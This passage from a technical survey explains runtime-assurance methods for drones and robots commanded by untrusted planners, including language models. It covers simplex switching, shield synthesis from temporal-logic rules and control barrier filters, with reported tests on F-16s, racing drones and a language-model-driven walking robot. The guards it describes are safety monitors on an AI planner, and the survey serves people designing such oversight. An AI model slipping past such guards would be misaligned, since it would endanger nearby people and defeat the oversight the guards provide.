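Once the drone has retreated, the planner can usually resume the mission. If the decision logic returned control at the same distance at which it had switched to the backup controller, the planner might steer the drone straight toward the gutter again, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

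In SOTER, the backup keeps control until the drone enters a second, smaller set of states, called "safer", from which no command could break a rule within two check intervals. The planner can then run for at least a short time before the backup takes over again. Desai and colleagues also require that the backup always reach the safer set eventually, because otherwise the planner might never regain control. This requirement matters only for completing the mission, and the safety proof doesn't depend on it.

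The engineer has to choose the size of the gap. A small gap lets the planner fly more of the mission but causes more switching. Even a large gap may only make the switching less frequent. Suppose the backup takes over at 26 m from the roofer and hands control back at 35 m. If the planner's goal is still the gutter, it would accelerate to 8 m/s and trigger the backup again after about two seconds.

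A better remedy is to tell the planner about the intervention and require a new plan before returning control to it. The drone could return home after, say, three failed plans. Unlike an ordinary flight controller, a language model can read the reason for a refusal and propose another route.

### Proving the backup or checking its plan

The original simplex design requires a proof, before takeoff, that the backup controller is safe from every state in the recoverable set. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove this for braking in a straight line, but a proof may be infeasible for a drone that has to find a way out between a chimney, a tree and two people.

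Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement. Their backup can be any program, even a faulty one, because a trusted decision module checks each plan it produces. For the roof drone, one cycle would run as follows:

1. The language-model planner proposes the next command, for example to fly towards the gutter for half a second.
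2. The backup program adds a way out to that command, such as "then brake, back away, climb to 25 m and hover".
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If it breaks no rule and ends in a state where the drone can safely remain, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command.
4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and executes the next command of the last sequence that passed.

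The proof of safety relies on the drone starting with a safe sequence and the module replacing it only with another that has passed the check. The drone therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever mistakes the planner and the backup make. A second theorem addresses needless interference. The planner keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe sequence available, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

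Mehmood and colleagues tested the idea on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of each other. The backup used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft flew with the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the runtime check, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, staying at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

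The check also reduced unnecessary detours. In the test with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The black-box version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly much closer to their direct routes.

The main objection is that the decision module has to do in flight what engineers used to do beforehand, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft and enough computing power. In a smaller test with seven ground robots, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds, so one processor could look ahead 110 seconds for a single aircraft but only about 7 seconds for fifteen. The fifteen aircraft took nearly two minutes to cross the circle, so a real system of that size would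 need many processors or faster code. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional proofs need an accurate model too, and that if a check runs out of time, the mission loses some progress but stays safe.

In both of these tests, the stored sequence specified what every vehicle would do, but it can't specify how a person such as the roofer will move. If the roofer can walk at 1.5 m/s, their possible positions after ten seconds fill a circle with a radius of 15 m, and a safe sequence has to avoid all of it. The sequence must therefore be short or end somewhere people can't reach. A stored sequence can also become unsafe if the roofer starts to run.

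The two approaches work well together for the roof drone. Engineers can verify the retreat and climb in advance for open space. An unverified program can do the harder search for a way out among obstacles, with the module checking its plans. If the program finds nothing, the drone can still use the verified manoeuvre, provided the decision logic has kept it where that manoeuvre works.

### Tests on drones

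Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a small quadrotor and in simulation. On a course of four waypoints, the untrusted controller took 10 s on average but sometimes flew into areas occupied by obstacles. The backup controller alone took 24 s. With SOTER switching between them, the drone took 14 s.

They then simulated 104 hours of flight over a model city, about 1,500 km in total. The untrusted controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time, and a backup took over 109 times, avoiding a potential failure each time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Before each crash, the decision logic had correctly ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the backup program in time.

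The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, so the crashes do not contradict it, but they show how much depends on that assumption. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent such crashes. SOTER's tests also left out wind and moving obstacles, and the proof assumes accurate position estimates, so both are weak evidence for a rule about people.

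SAIF Autonomy, a company that builds runtime-assurance systems, has tried the design on a drone controlled by a language model. Harris (2025), in *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, reports four scenarios with a small drone. In the first, the guard enforced restricted zones that applied only at certain times. In the second, it predicted a conflict with another aircraft and steered the drone east before the mission resumed. In the fourth, it made many small corrections in a narrow air corridor.

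Harris describes only the third scenario as using the language model, which controlled a search while the guard prevented any violation of the defined restrictions. Harris doesn't report the number of flights or interventions, so the result shows that the language model and guard can work together, but not how reliably. The restrictions were mostly about airspace, and no scenario included a person on the ground.

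The requirements that came out of the trials may be their more useful product. The language-model controller must be able to handle a refused command. The guard must avoid frequent switching, decide within a fixed time, and log every intervention with its reason. Engineers must also prove that each recovery manoeuvre prevents the type of violation it is meant for. Harris lists verification of the guard's own components as future work, so this last requirement had not yet been met.

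Shield AI, an American defence company, describes a similar guard for its autonomous flight software. According to the company article *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the guard prevented a remote-control aircraft from flying into simulated terrain in August 2025, when the autonomous software had planned a route into it. This case is closer to the F-16's automatic recovery than to rule P, because terrain does not move.

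### Aviation standards and machine-checked proofs

Aviation engineers normally establish that software is safe while they design it, which they can't readily do for a language model. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the international standards organisation ASTM, provides a framework for runtime assurance as an alternative. Under this framework, the complex function, here the planner, can remain unassured if a guard limits what it can do.

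According to the scope published on AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* page, the guard's own components must still meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment sets. The more harm the planner could cause, the more rigorously the monitor, the decision logic and the backup must be developed. Shield AI is building its guard to this standard.

NASA researchers have provided part of the mathematics for such work. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify a general theorem about the simplex architecture. To apply it to a particular drone, an engineer has to prove three things:

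- The drone starts in a safe state, with either the switching condition or a chosen handover condition satisfied.
- While the untrusted controller flies between checks, the drone stays safe, and whenever the switching condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the backup keeps the drone safe for as long as it runs.

If the backup can return control to the untrusted controller, the engineer must also prove that the switching condition holds at that moment. None of these steps requires a description of the untrusted controller's code, although the examples assume limits on the drone's speed.

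In one example, a drone follows another while keeping a minimum distance, and its backup controller brakes to the lowest speed the leader might fly. This is rule P with a drone in place of the person. The attempt to prove it showed that the time between checks must not exceed the time needed to eliminate the largest possible speed difference by braking.

In this example, with a speed difference of 8 m/s, braking of 4 m/s² and checks 0.5 s apart, the follower needs 12 m on top of the minimum distance, as before. The switching condition printed in the paper gives only 7.5 m, less than the braking distance alone. This is probably a misprint, since PVS should have rejected a proof based on it, but the proof would not cover a guard that used the printed condition. Slagel and colleagues do not address the practical difficulties of deploying a guard in an industrial system.

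In the United States, the legal status of such a guard depends partly on Part 108, a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rule is not yet final. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that manufacturers would declare that their drones comply with industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining the traditional certification for each aircraft type. Manufacturers could use F3269-21 in this way only if the FAA accepted it for that purpose.

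Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final text of Part 108 for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making it public. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Manufacturers cannot use the rule's declaration process until the rule takes effect.

In Europe, by contrast, EASA excludes autonomous drones from the lower-risk open category, so the operator of a drone flown by a language model would generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the particular operation. A guard built to F3269-21 could be evidence in that assessment, but the operator would still have to show that the guard's backup manoeuvre is safe where the drone will fly.

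## Shields computed from temporal-logic rules

A shield is more general than a backup controller, which relies on one manoeuvre that engineers chose in advance, such as retreating and climbing. Before takeoff, a program uses the rule to find every state from which the drone can still avoid a violation, whatever happens around it. During the flight, the shield keeps the drone within those states.

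The method comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify. In one of their examples, a traffic-light controller must never give both roads at a crossing green, must give both red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must give both red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield is a small extra circuit that changes the controller's output only when that output would break one of these rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. They added a model of the surroundings, which a drone's shield also needs.

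### Rule L as a two-player game

Rule L limits each stay within 15 m of the neighbour's window to 30 s. Suppose the shield checks once a second, and the drone can fly straight out at 5 m/s without losing time to acceleration. A program computes the shield in three steps and the drone uses it in a fourth:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton. It has a state for "outside the line", one for each second from 0 to 29 spent inside, and a "violated" state for a drone that is still inside at second 30.
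2. Combine the automaton with a model of the drone. Here the model is just the distance left to the line, in whole metres from 1 to 15. Thirty timer values and 15 distances, plus "outside" and "violated", give 452 states.
3. Treat the result as a game. Each second, one player picks the drone's action and the other picks whatever the drone cannot control, here the wind. Working backwards from "violated", mark a state as dangerous if the second player can answer every action of the drone with a move into "violated" or a state already marked. Stop when there is nothing left to mark. The remaining states are the *winning region*.
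4. In flight, allow an action only if the drone stays in the winning region whatever the other player does. Replace any other action with one that passes this test.

At the glass, the drone is 15 m from the line and needs 3 s to leave. It can hover there until second 27, when the shield replaces "hover" with "fly out". If a headwind can cut its speed to 3 m/s, leaving can take 5 s, so the shield must act at second 25.

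| Seconds spent inside | Furthest the drone may be from the line at 5 m/s | At 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 m | 15 m |
| 26 | 15 m | 12 m |
| 27 | 15 m | 9 m |
| 28 | 10 m | 6 m |
| 29 | 5 m | 3 m |

The headwind raises the number of dangerous states from 15 to 30. Unless the model includes a wind reading, the shield has to use the right-hand column on calm days too.

Step 1 works because a timer that counts whole seconds has a finite number of values. Engineers therefore compute shields from LTL or from rules about sampled signals, not from STL in continuous time.

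Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres flow in per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The game has 602 states. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action is sure to prevent.

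The shield can go before the planner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or go after the planner and correct any unsafe action it chooses. In the second arrangement, a language model can serve as the planner without modification. The planner can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield passes on the first safe one.

### When no shield exists

Suppose the drone takes off from a narrow passage beneath the neighbour's window, with a wall at one end and branches overhead. The open end is 15 m from the window. The roofer stops at the open end, 12 m from the drone, to make a phone call. To leave, the drone must pass within 10 m of the roofer, which breaks rule P. If it waits, it breaks rule L at second 30. Landing doesn't help, because the drone would still be within 15 m of the window.

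The backward calculation therefore marks the takeoff state as dangerous, so no shield can enforce both P and L. Specialists call such a set of rules *unrealizable*. If the drone took off from the street instead, a shield would exist, but it would never let the drone into the passage while someone could block the way out.

An engineer who learns only that a specification is unrealizable has little information about why. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for a short sequence of environment inputs that forces a violation. In their smallest example, the environment picks a whole number $x$ each turn and the system answers with a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$. The environment forces a violation by picking 1 and then 2, because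 the system's second answer must then be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is.

Their program uses a solver to check whether one outside event is enough to force a violation, then two, then three. It first looks for a fixed sequence of events that forces a violation whatever the system does, like the roofer's walk to the end of the passage. Some rule sets fail only against an environment that reacts to the system. With two exits, for example, the roofer would have to see which one the drone was heading for. Finding such a strategy is usually harder, but every unrealizable safety specification has one of finite length.

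Once the engineer knows the cause, they can repair the problem in several ways, most of which Tumova and colleagues list in their survey. The engineer can loosen a rule, for instance by allowing 60 s near the window, or add an assumption, such as that nobody blocks the exit for more than 20 s. Changing the drone may also work, if a smaller one could climb out between the branches. Otherwise the engineer has to use a rulebook to decide which rule the drone may break.

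### Rules that a shield can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property, such as "never enter the yard before permission", forbids something bad, and any violation can be identified after a finite time. "Eventually finish the inspection" is a *liveness property*. The monitor can never report a violation of it, because the drone might still finish later, however much time it has wasted.

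Halting is of little use to a drone in flight. Bloem and colleagues describe later mechanisms that suppress actions, insert new ones, or delay actions until the whole sequence is known to be safe. A shield cannot delay actions this way, because it must send an acceptable command at every step without knowing what comes next.

Later work, by David Basin and colleagues among others, separated the events a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. For the roof rules, this distinction determines most of what a shield can do:

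| Rule | What the shield cannot control | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| P (people) | where people walk | the 10 m distance, if the drone can outpace them and has room to retreat |
| L (lingering) | the clock and the wind | the 30 s limit, if the way out stays open and the wind stays within the model's limit |
| A (access), with permanent permission | whether the resident answers | no entry before permission, if the wind cannot push the drone in |
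| A, with permission that the resident can withdraw | when the resident withdraws it | a complete ban on entry |
| T (time) | wind, obstacles and the progress of the inspection | a landing within five minutes, but not a finished inspection |

In the fourth row, the shield keeps the drone out of the yard even when the resident has given permission. The resident could withdraw permission at any time, and a drone in the yard would then immediately violate the rule, so every state in the yard is dangerous. Allowing ten seconds to leave makes the rule enforceable wherever the drone can reach the edge of the yard in that time.

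Rule T is a safety property because it has a deadline, but a shield that only blocks actions cannot make a planner take the photographs. A shield that replaces actions can force a landing by issuing that command itself, but it would need its own inspection planner to force the inspection to be completed.

A shield can at least keep the goal reachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of blocking any action that would drain the battery before the drone reaches its destination. The drone then eventually arrives if the planner keeps trying new actions, but a planner that circles the chimney forever will never finish, even though it satisfies the shield.

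### Shields for drone missions

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a shield similar to the anti-loitering shield. In a simulated surveillance mission, it sits between a drone's autopilot and a human operator with planning software. The mission has 15 waypoints and six rules, one of which requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps. When the planner orders the drone to loiter at a waypoint in the zone, the shield sends the drone to a neighbouring waypoint outside it.

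If the planner continues after this correction as though the drone were still in the zone, its next waypoint may be impossible to reach directly from the drone's actual position. The shield then has to change that command too, and the corrections can continue indefinitely. Where possible, Humphrey and colleagues' shield ends them within a guaranteed number of steps. Otherwise, it relies on the planner to give it a chance to catch up, for instance by ordering the drone to loiter again. With a language-model planner, the simpler remedy is to tell it the drone's actual position after each correction.

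The time to compute these shields depended heavily on the deadlines. On a laptop, a shield that only kept the drone to connected waypoints took half a second to compute for eight waypoints and 12 seconds for 15. Adding a rule to return home within ten steps of a low-battery signal raised the time for 15 waypoints to 690 seconds. None of the reported runs combined all six rules, and no drone flew with the shield.

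*Shield synthesis*, a later article that shares Bloem and colleagues' title, also applies shields to human operators who plan drone missions. It identifies the further difficulty of giving the operator a simple explanation of each intervention.

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a simulated delivery drone that was learning its route. They modeled a second drone on the same grid as actively trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, even during training. The unshielded drone eventually learned a route about as good, but only after many violations.

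Researchers have used related methods on real drones, but to generate the drone's own behaviour rather than to correct an untrusted planner. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* computes a winning set before takeoff and builds the drone's behaviour from it. The section on monitors described its flight in a small room. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a drone supervised by a state machine that a program generated from a specification. If the drone fails to complete its planned trajectory, the specification requires the state machine to log the failure and then land the drone. These demonstrations show that a computed strategy can run on flight hardware, but they are weaker evidence that a shield can handle a language model's commands.

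### A language model and a four-legged robot

The most direct test with a language model used a simulated walking robot. In *SafeTap* (2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez encode each command to the robot in 17 bits, which specify the gait, one of 16 speeds, which feet touch the ground, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery level. Together they allow about 137 billion combinations at each step. The synthesis program avoids listing them all by using conditions such as "speed at most 3".

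At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into the 17 bits. The shield looks up its current state in a table, then either passes the command on or computes a replacement. One rule limits the robot's speed on slippery ground, another forbids galloping on steep slopes, and a third requires the robot to eventually return to a walk after a disturbance. The third rule is a liveness property, but the shield can enforce it because it can issue the "walk" command itself.

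Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios on each of four robot designs, with 1,000 steps (20 s) per scenario:

| Source of the instructions | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Language-model planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, an operator's instructions led to about one violation per scenario. Another copy of the language model generated the explanations in the last row. In longer runs, these explanations reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by 59% but did not eliminate them, so the planner still needed the shield.

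The robot also received 160 scenarios of odd requests, such as "Show us how nervous you are". These caused 123 unsafe actions without the shield and none with it. However, the shield reduced the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08 on the 16-level scale.

The shield took 0.095 milliseconds per step on average, and the robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The paper reports 3.58 milliseconds for the language model's translation, which is implausibly fast for a full reply from a model of that size. If the real delay is closer to a second, the robot could not wait for a new translation at every step. The shield's figure is more believable because the shield only looks up a table entry and does a little arithmetic.

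The zeros show that the software implements its rules correctly, as expected from the proof. They are weaker evidence that the rules keep the robot upright. Without the shield, the odd requests caused an average of 26 instability events per robot design, but Rodríguez and Sánchez do not report the corresponding number with the shield. The simulator also supplied the terrain and slope readings directly, and they leave sensor noise, uncertain perception and tests on a physical robot to future work.

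### Too many states and too much caution

A shield for the roof drone would have to track more states. If a garden 40 m long, 40 m wide and 30 m high is divided into one-metre cubes, the drone has 48,000 possible positions. The 30 timer values for rule L raise the total to 1.4 million states. One person on the ground, with 1,600 possible positions, raises it to 2.3 billion, and a second person raises it to 3.7 trillion. These totals leave out everyone's speed. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states, so the calculation would become impractical with the second person.

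Five-metre cubes reduce the total for two people to about 47 million, but they make distances less precise. If one empty cube separates the drone from a person in a straight line, the gap could be anything from 5 to 15 m. The shield has to treat it as 5 m and forbid the position, so rule P would sometimes keep the drone almost 15 m from the person. A coarse time step has a similar effect, because the shield must allow for everything that could happen before its next check.

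Some remedies reduce the number of states without adding this caution. Könighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Tumova and colleagues describe restricted forms of LTL that avoid the largest automata. An engineer could also compute separate shields for P and L, but in the blocked passage one shield would command the drone to leave while the other commanded it to stay.

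*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) checks actions in a drone flight controller by calculating the range of states each could lead to. An action passes if that range contains no obstacle and the drone could still return to its current state, which the method treats as safe. This works for walls but would need changes for rule L, because a hover that was safe at second 10 may not be safe at second 29, and for rule P, because the roofer may have moved into the space the drone just left.

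Even an exact shield can stall a mission, because a drone that never takes off satisfies a rule about keeping its distance from people in flight. The usual remedy is to limit the hazards the shield must handle, for example by assuming that people walk no faster than 1.5 m/s. If a child runs faster than that, the guarantee no longer applies. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the drone's player, so the shield may choose any action afterwards. The engineer therefore has to add a separate fallback, such as braking or landing.

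Another remedy is to accept a small risk. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the delivery drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% chance of a crash within the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster.

These limits apply separately at each step, so the risks can add up. Könighofer and colleagues describe a case in which the shield must keep the chance of failure within four steps at or below 10%, and one action carries exactly that chance. The shield allows the action each time because the drone could always take the safest actions afterwards. A drone that takes the action four times has a 34% chance of failure.

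### Checking one mission in many environments

Checks before takeoff can reveal some dangerous situations. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) checks a fixed mission policy against a family of environments. It uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true. The unknowns include the positions of obstacles, the shapes of no-fly zones and the altitude limits, all within stated bounds. In the model, the drone moves in steps, its battery drains, and it enters an "emergency" state when it can no longer recover safely.

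The solver then searches for an environment and a flight that together break the mission's requirements. If it finds such a pair, the engineer gets a concrete failure to study, such as a chimney and a no-fly zone that force a detour too long for the battery. If it proves that no such pair exists, the policy is correct for every environment in the family. Simulating a thousand gardens could not establish this, because the policy might still fail in an untested one.

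The proof applies only within its bounds, so if they allow three obstacles and 60 steps, it does not cover a garden with four obstacles or a flight of 61 steps. The environments in the family differ in site layout but not in how people move, so the check suits fixed hazards better than rule P. The check also needs a fixed policy, which a language model does not provide. An engineer could instead check the finished flight plan, or the backup manoeuvre, before takeoff.

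## Filters that adjust control commands

A *command filter* adjusts a continuous command, such as a speed or an acceleration, and changes it more as the danger grows. A simplex switch instead hands the drone over completely to a backup controller, and a shield replaces one listed action with another. Suppose the language-model planner commands the roof drone to fly at 8 m/s towards a gutter where a roofer is working. The filter leaves the command unchanged while the roofer is far away, slows the drone as it gets closer, and stops it before it breaks rule P (stay at least 10 m from any person). The planner keeps some control almost up to the limit, so the drone can still photograph the roof from 12 m away.

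*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats this type of filter as the main way to correct a model's commands before they take effect.

### The barrier condition

An engineer first defines a function $h$ that must not become negative. For rule P, it is the margin of the STL predicate, $h = d - 10$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The states with $h \ge 0$ form the *safe set*. The drone stays in this set if every command satisfies the barrier condition

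$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. If at least one command satisfies the condition in every safe state, $h$ is a *control barrier function*.

The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$. With $k = 0.5$ per second, the drone may approach a stationary person at up to 8 m/s when it is 26 m away, 4 m/s at 18 m, and 1 m/s at 12 m.

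The filter then looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{planner}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Suppose the roofer is 14 m due north of the drone, and the planner commands 5 m/s north and 3 m/s east. The approach speed limit is 2 m/s, so the filter reduces the northward speed to 2 m/s and leaves the eastward speed unchanged.

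*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the condition that also accounts for other moving objects. If the roofer walks towards the drone at 1.5 m/s, that speed counts towards the limit on how fast the margin may shrink. At 12 m the limit is 1 m/s, so the drone has to back away at 0.5 m/s. At 10 m the limit is zero, so it has to back away at 1.5 m/s.

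These examples assume that the drone can change speed instantly, but its motors control acceleration, which affects the distance only after the speed has changed. Molnar and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to turn the speed limit into a second barrier. For a stationary roofer and an approach speed of $v$, this barrier is $h_e = 0.5(d - 10) - v$. The filter then limits the acceleration so that $h_e$ stays non-negative as well.

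The motors also limit how hard the drone can brake. Slowing from 8 m/s along the curve for $k = 0.5$ takes 4 m/s² of braking at the start, which is the roof drone's maximum. With $k = 2$, the filter would allow 8 m/s at 14 m from the roofer. The drone needs 8 m to stop, so it would end up 6 m away. The filter could still calculate a command that satisfies the barrier condition, but the motors could not carry it out. An engineer can clamp the command to what the motors can do or relax the condition, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that either change loses the formal guarantee.

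### Mixing in a backup manoeuvre

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that builds the limits of the controls into its calculation of $h$. It repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. Simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, from the current position and speed.
2. Set $h$ to the smallest safety margin at any moment of the manoeuvre. This includes a margin for the final state, which must be one where the aircraft can safely remain.
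3. Mix the two commands, giving the backup a weight of $\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$ and the planner the rest:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{planner}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}.$$

Take the roof drone's braking of 4 m/s², and assume there is no delay and the roofer stands still. At 20 m and 8 m/s, the drone would need 8 m to stop and would come to rest 12 m from the roofer, so $h$ is 2 m. With $\beta = 1$ per metre, the backup's weight is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. At 18 m, $h$ is zero and the weight is 100%. If the planner orders a steady 8 m/s, the filter brakes as follows:

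| Distance at 8 m/s (m) | $h$ (m) | Backup's weight | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.001 |
| 22 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 2 | 13.5% | 0.54 |
| 19 | 1 | 36.8% | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0 | 100% | 4 |

A slower drone, at 20 m and 4 m/s, could stop in 2 m, so $h$ is 8 m and the filter barely affects it. A smaller $\beta$ makes the filter start braking earlier and more gently.

The safety proof depends on the backup having full control at $h = 0$ and still being able to keep the drone within the limit. If both commands are within the motors' limits, a weighted average of them normally is too.

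Guardrails grew out of work on drones. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated pendulum to compare blending with a filter that searches for the nearest safe command. Blending took about a tenth of the computing time. With both filters tuned to allow a fast approach to the limit, blending stayed smooth while the other filter began to oscillate.

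But blending weakens the whole command, including the parts that are safe. Suppose the drone is almost stationary 10.5 m from the roofer, and the planner orders it to move sideways at 2 m/s. The margin is about 0.5 m, so a braking backup gets 61% of the weight and cuts the speed to about 0.8 m/s. A filter that searches for the nearest safe command would leave the sideways speed unchanged.

### Tests on an F-16 and a racing drone

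Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They completed 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and report success on all of them. A human flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from the geofence. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the fence while the filter, with nearly all the weight, kept the aircraft parallel to it. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always had partial control.

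The results were worse for the load limit, which restricted the forces on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. Guardrails clamped the command, but the aircraft's actual load overshot the limits by fractions of a g. The software's model of the controls was simpler than the real system, and the engineers had not added a margin for the difference. A limit on the distance to a person would need such a margin.

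The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the backup more weight near the limit would have reduced this, but the researchers preferred to leave the pilot more control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the enforced limits prevented this. The researchers suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

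The earlier drone tests used a racing quadrotor. The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller and updated the command 400 times a second. The pilot flew at 104 km/h towards a virtual wall. The drone began braking 15 m away and never came closer than 1.7 m, although the pilot kept trying to cross. In a second test, the pilot cut the throttle at 70 m to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h before the filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground. In each of four other flights, the pilot tried to cross a boundary two to four times, and the filter prevented it every time.

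For these speeds, Singletary and colleagues divided $h$ by the drone's speed towards the boundary, so that the filter intervened early in a fast approach but left a slow one alone.

Stopping from over 100 km/h in about 13 m takes an average deceleration of roughly 3 g, far more than the roof drone can manage. Both sets of tests used only fixed boundaries, so the results are better evidence for geofences than for rule P. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good substitute for a faulty planner, but neither set of tests used a language model.

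### Drones that follow written directions

*ASMA* (Sanyal and Roy, 2024) applies barrier functions to a drone that follows directions such as "Go to the house on the left". One neural network detects objects in the camera image, and another matches them to the landmarks in the sentence. A planner joins the landmarks into a path. The barrier functions are "scene-aware" because the program builds them during the flight, using the camera's depth readings to locate obstacles. The minimum distance to an obstacle is 2 m, and the minimum angle between the direction of the obstacle and that of the target is 30 degrees.

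Sanyal and Roy tried two versions on a simulated quadrotor in a small neighbourhood and a city, with moving pedestrians. The reactive version adjusts the current command and steers the drone back if it crosses the limit. The predictive version includes the barrier condition while planning several steps ahead. They counted a flight as successful if it ended within 1 m of its target:

| Method | Success rate across eight instructions |
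|---|---|
| No barrier functions | 49–61% |
| Reactive | 87–92% |
| Predictive | 93–96% |

The drone therefore completed far more missions, but a mission could count as a success even if the drone came within 2 m of someone. Sanyal and Roy do not report its closest distances to pedestrians, so we cannot tell how well it would keep a rule like P. The system ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and they say it needs further optimisation to run on a drone. They tested it only in simulation, partly because flying near real pedestrians raises safety and regulatory problems.

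### Barriers that tighten before a deadline

The limits described so far stay the same throughout a flight, but an STL deadline needs a limit that tightens as time runs out. Tumova and colleagues give the general form as $b(x,t) = \gamma(t) + \mu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the predicate's margin and $\gamma$ is an allowance that the engineer designs to shrink to zero by the deadline.

Take a single visit to the neighbour's window, which must end within 30 s. The margin is $d_W - 15$, where $d_W$ is the distance to the window. If the allowance falls steadily from 15 m to zero over the 30 s, the barrier becomes

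$$b = (d_W - 15) + \left(15 - \tfrac{t}{2}\right) = d_W - \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

The drone may start at the glass, but it must be at least 5 m away at second 10 and 15 m away at second 30. If it hovers at 9 m and the filter uses $k = 0.5$, it must start moving away at second 16. At 2 m/s, ignoring acceleration time, it would need only 3 s to cover the remaining 6 m, so it could have waited until second 27. An allowance that shrank later would give the planner more time, but the required distance must not grow faster than the drone can fly.

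Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, construct such barriers for three operators. For "always", a non-negative barrier must guarantee that the predicate holds throughout the interval; for "eventually", that it holds at some moment in the interval; and for "until", that the second predicate holds at some moment and the first holds up to then. The method combines several barriers with the same smooth minimum that Silano and colleagues use, which is conservative. The program drops each barrier when its deadline passes. Lindemann and Dimarogonas tested the method on three ground robots.

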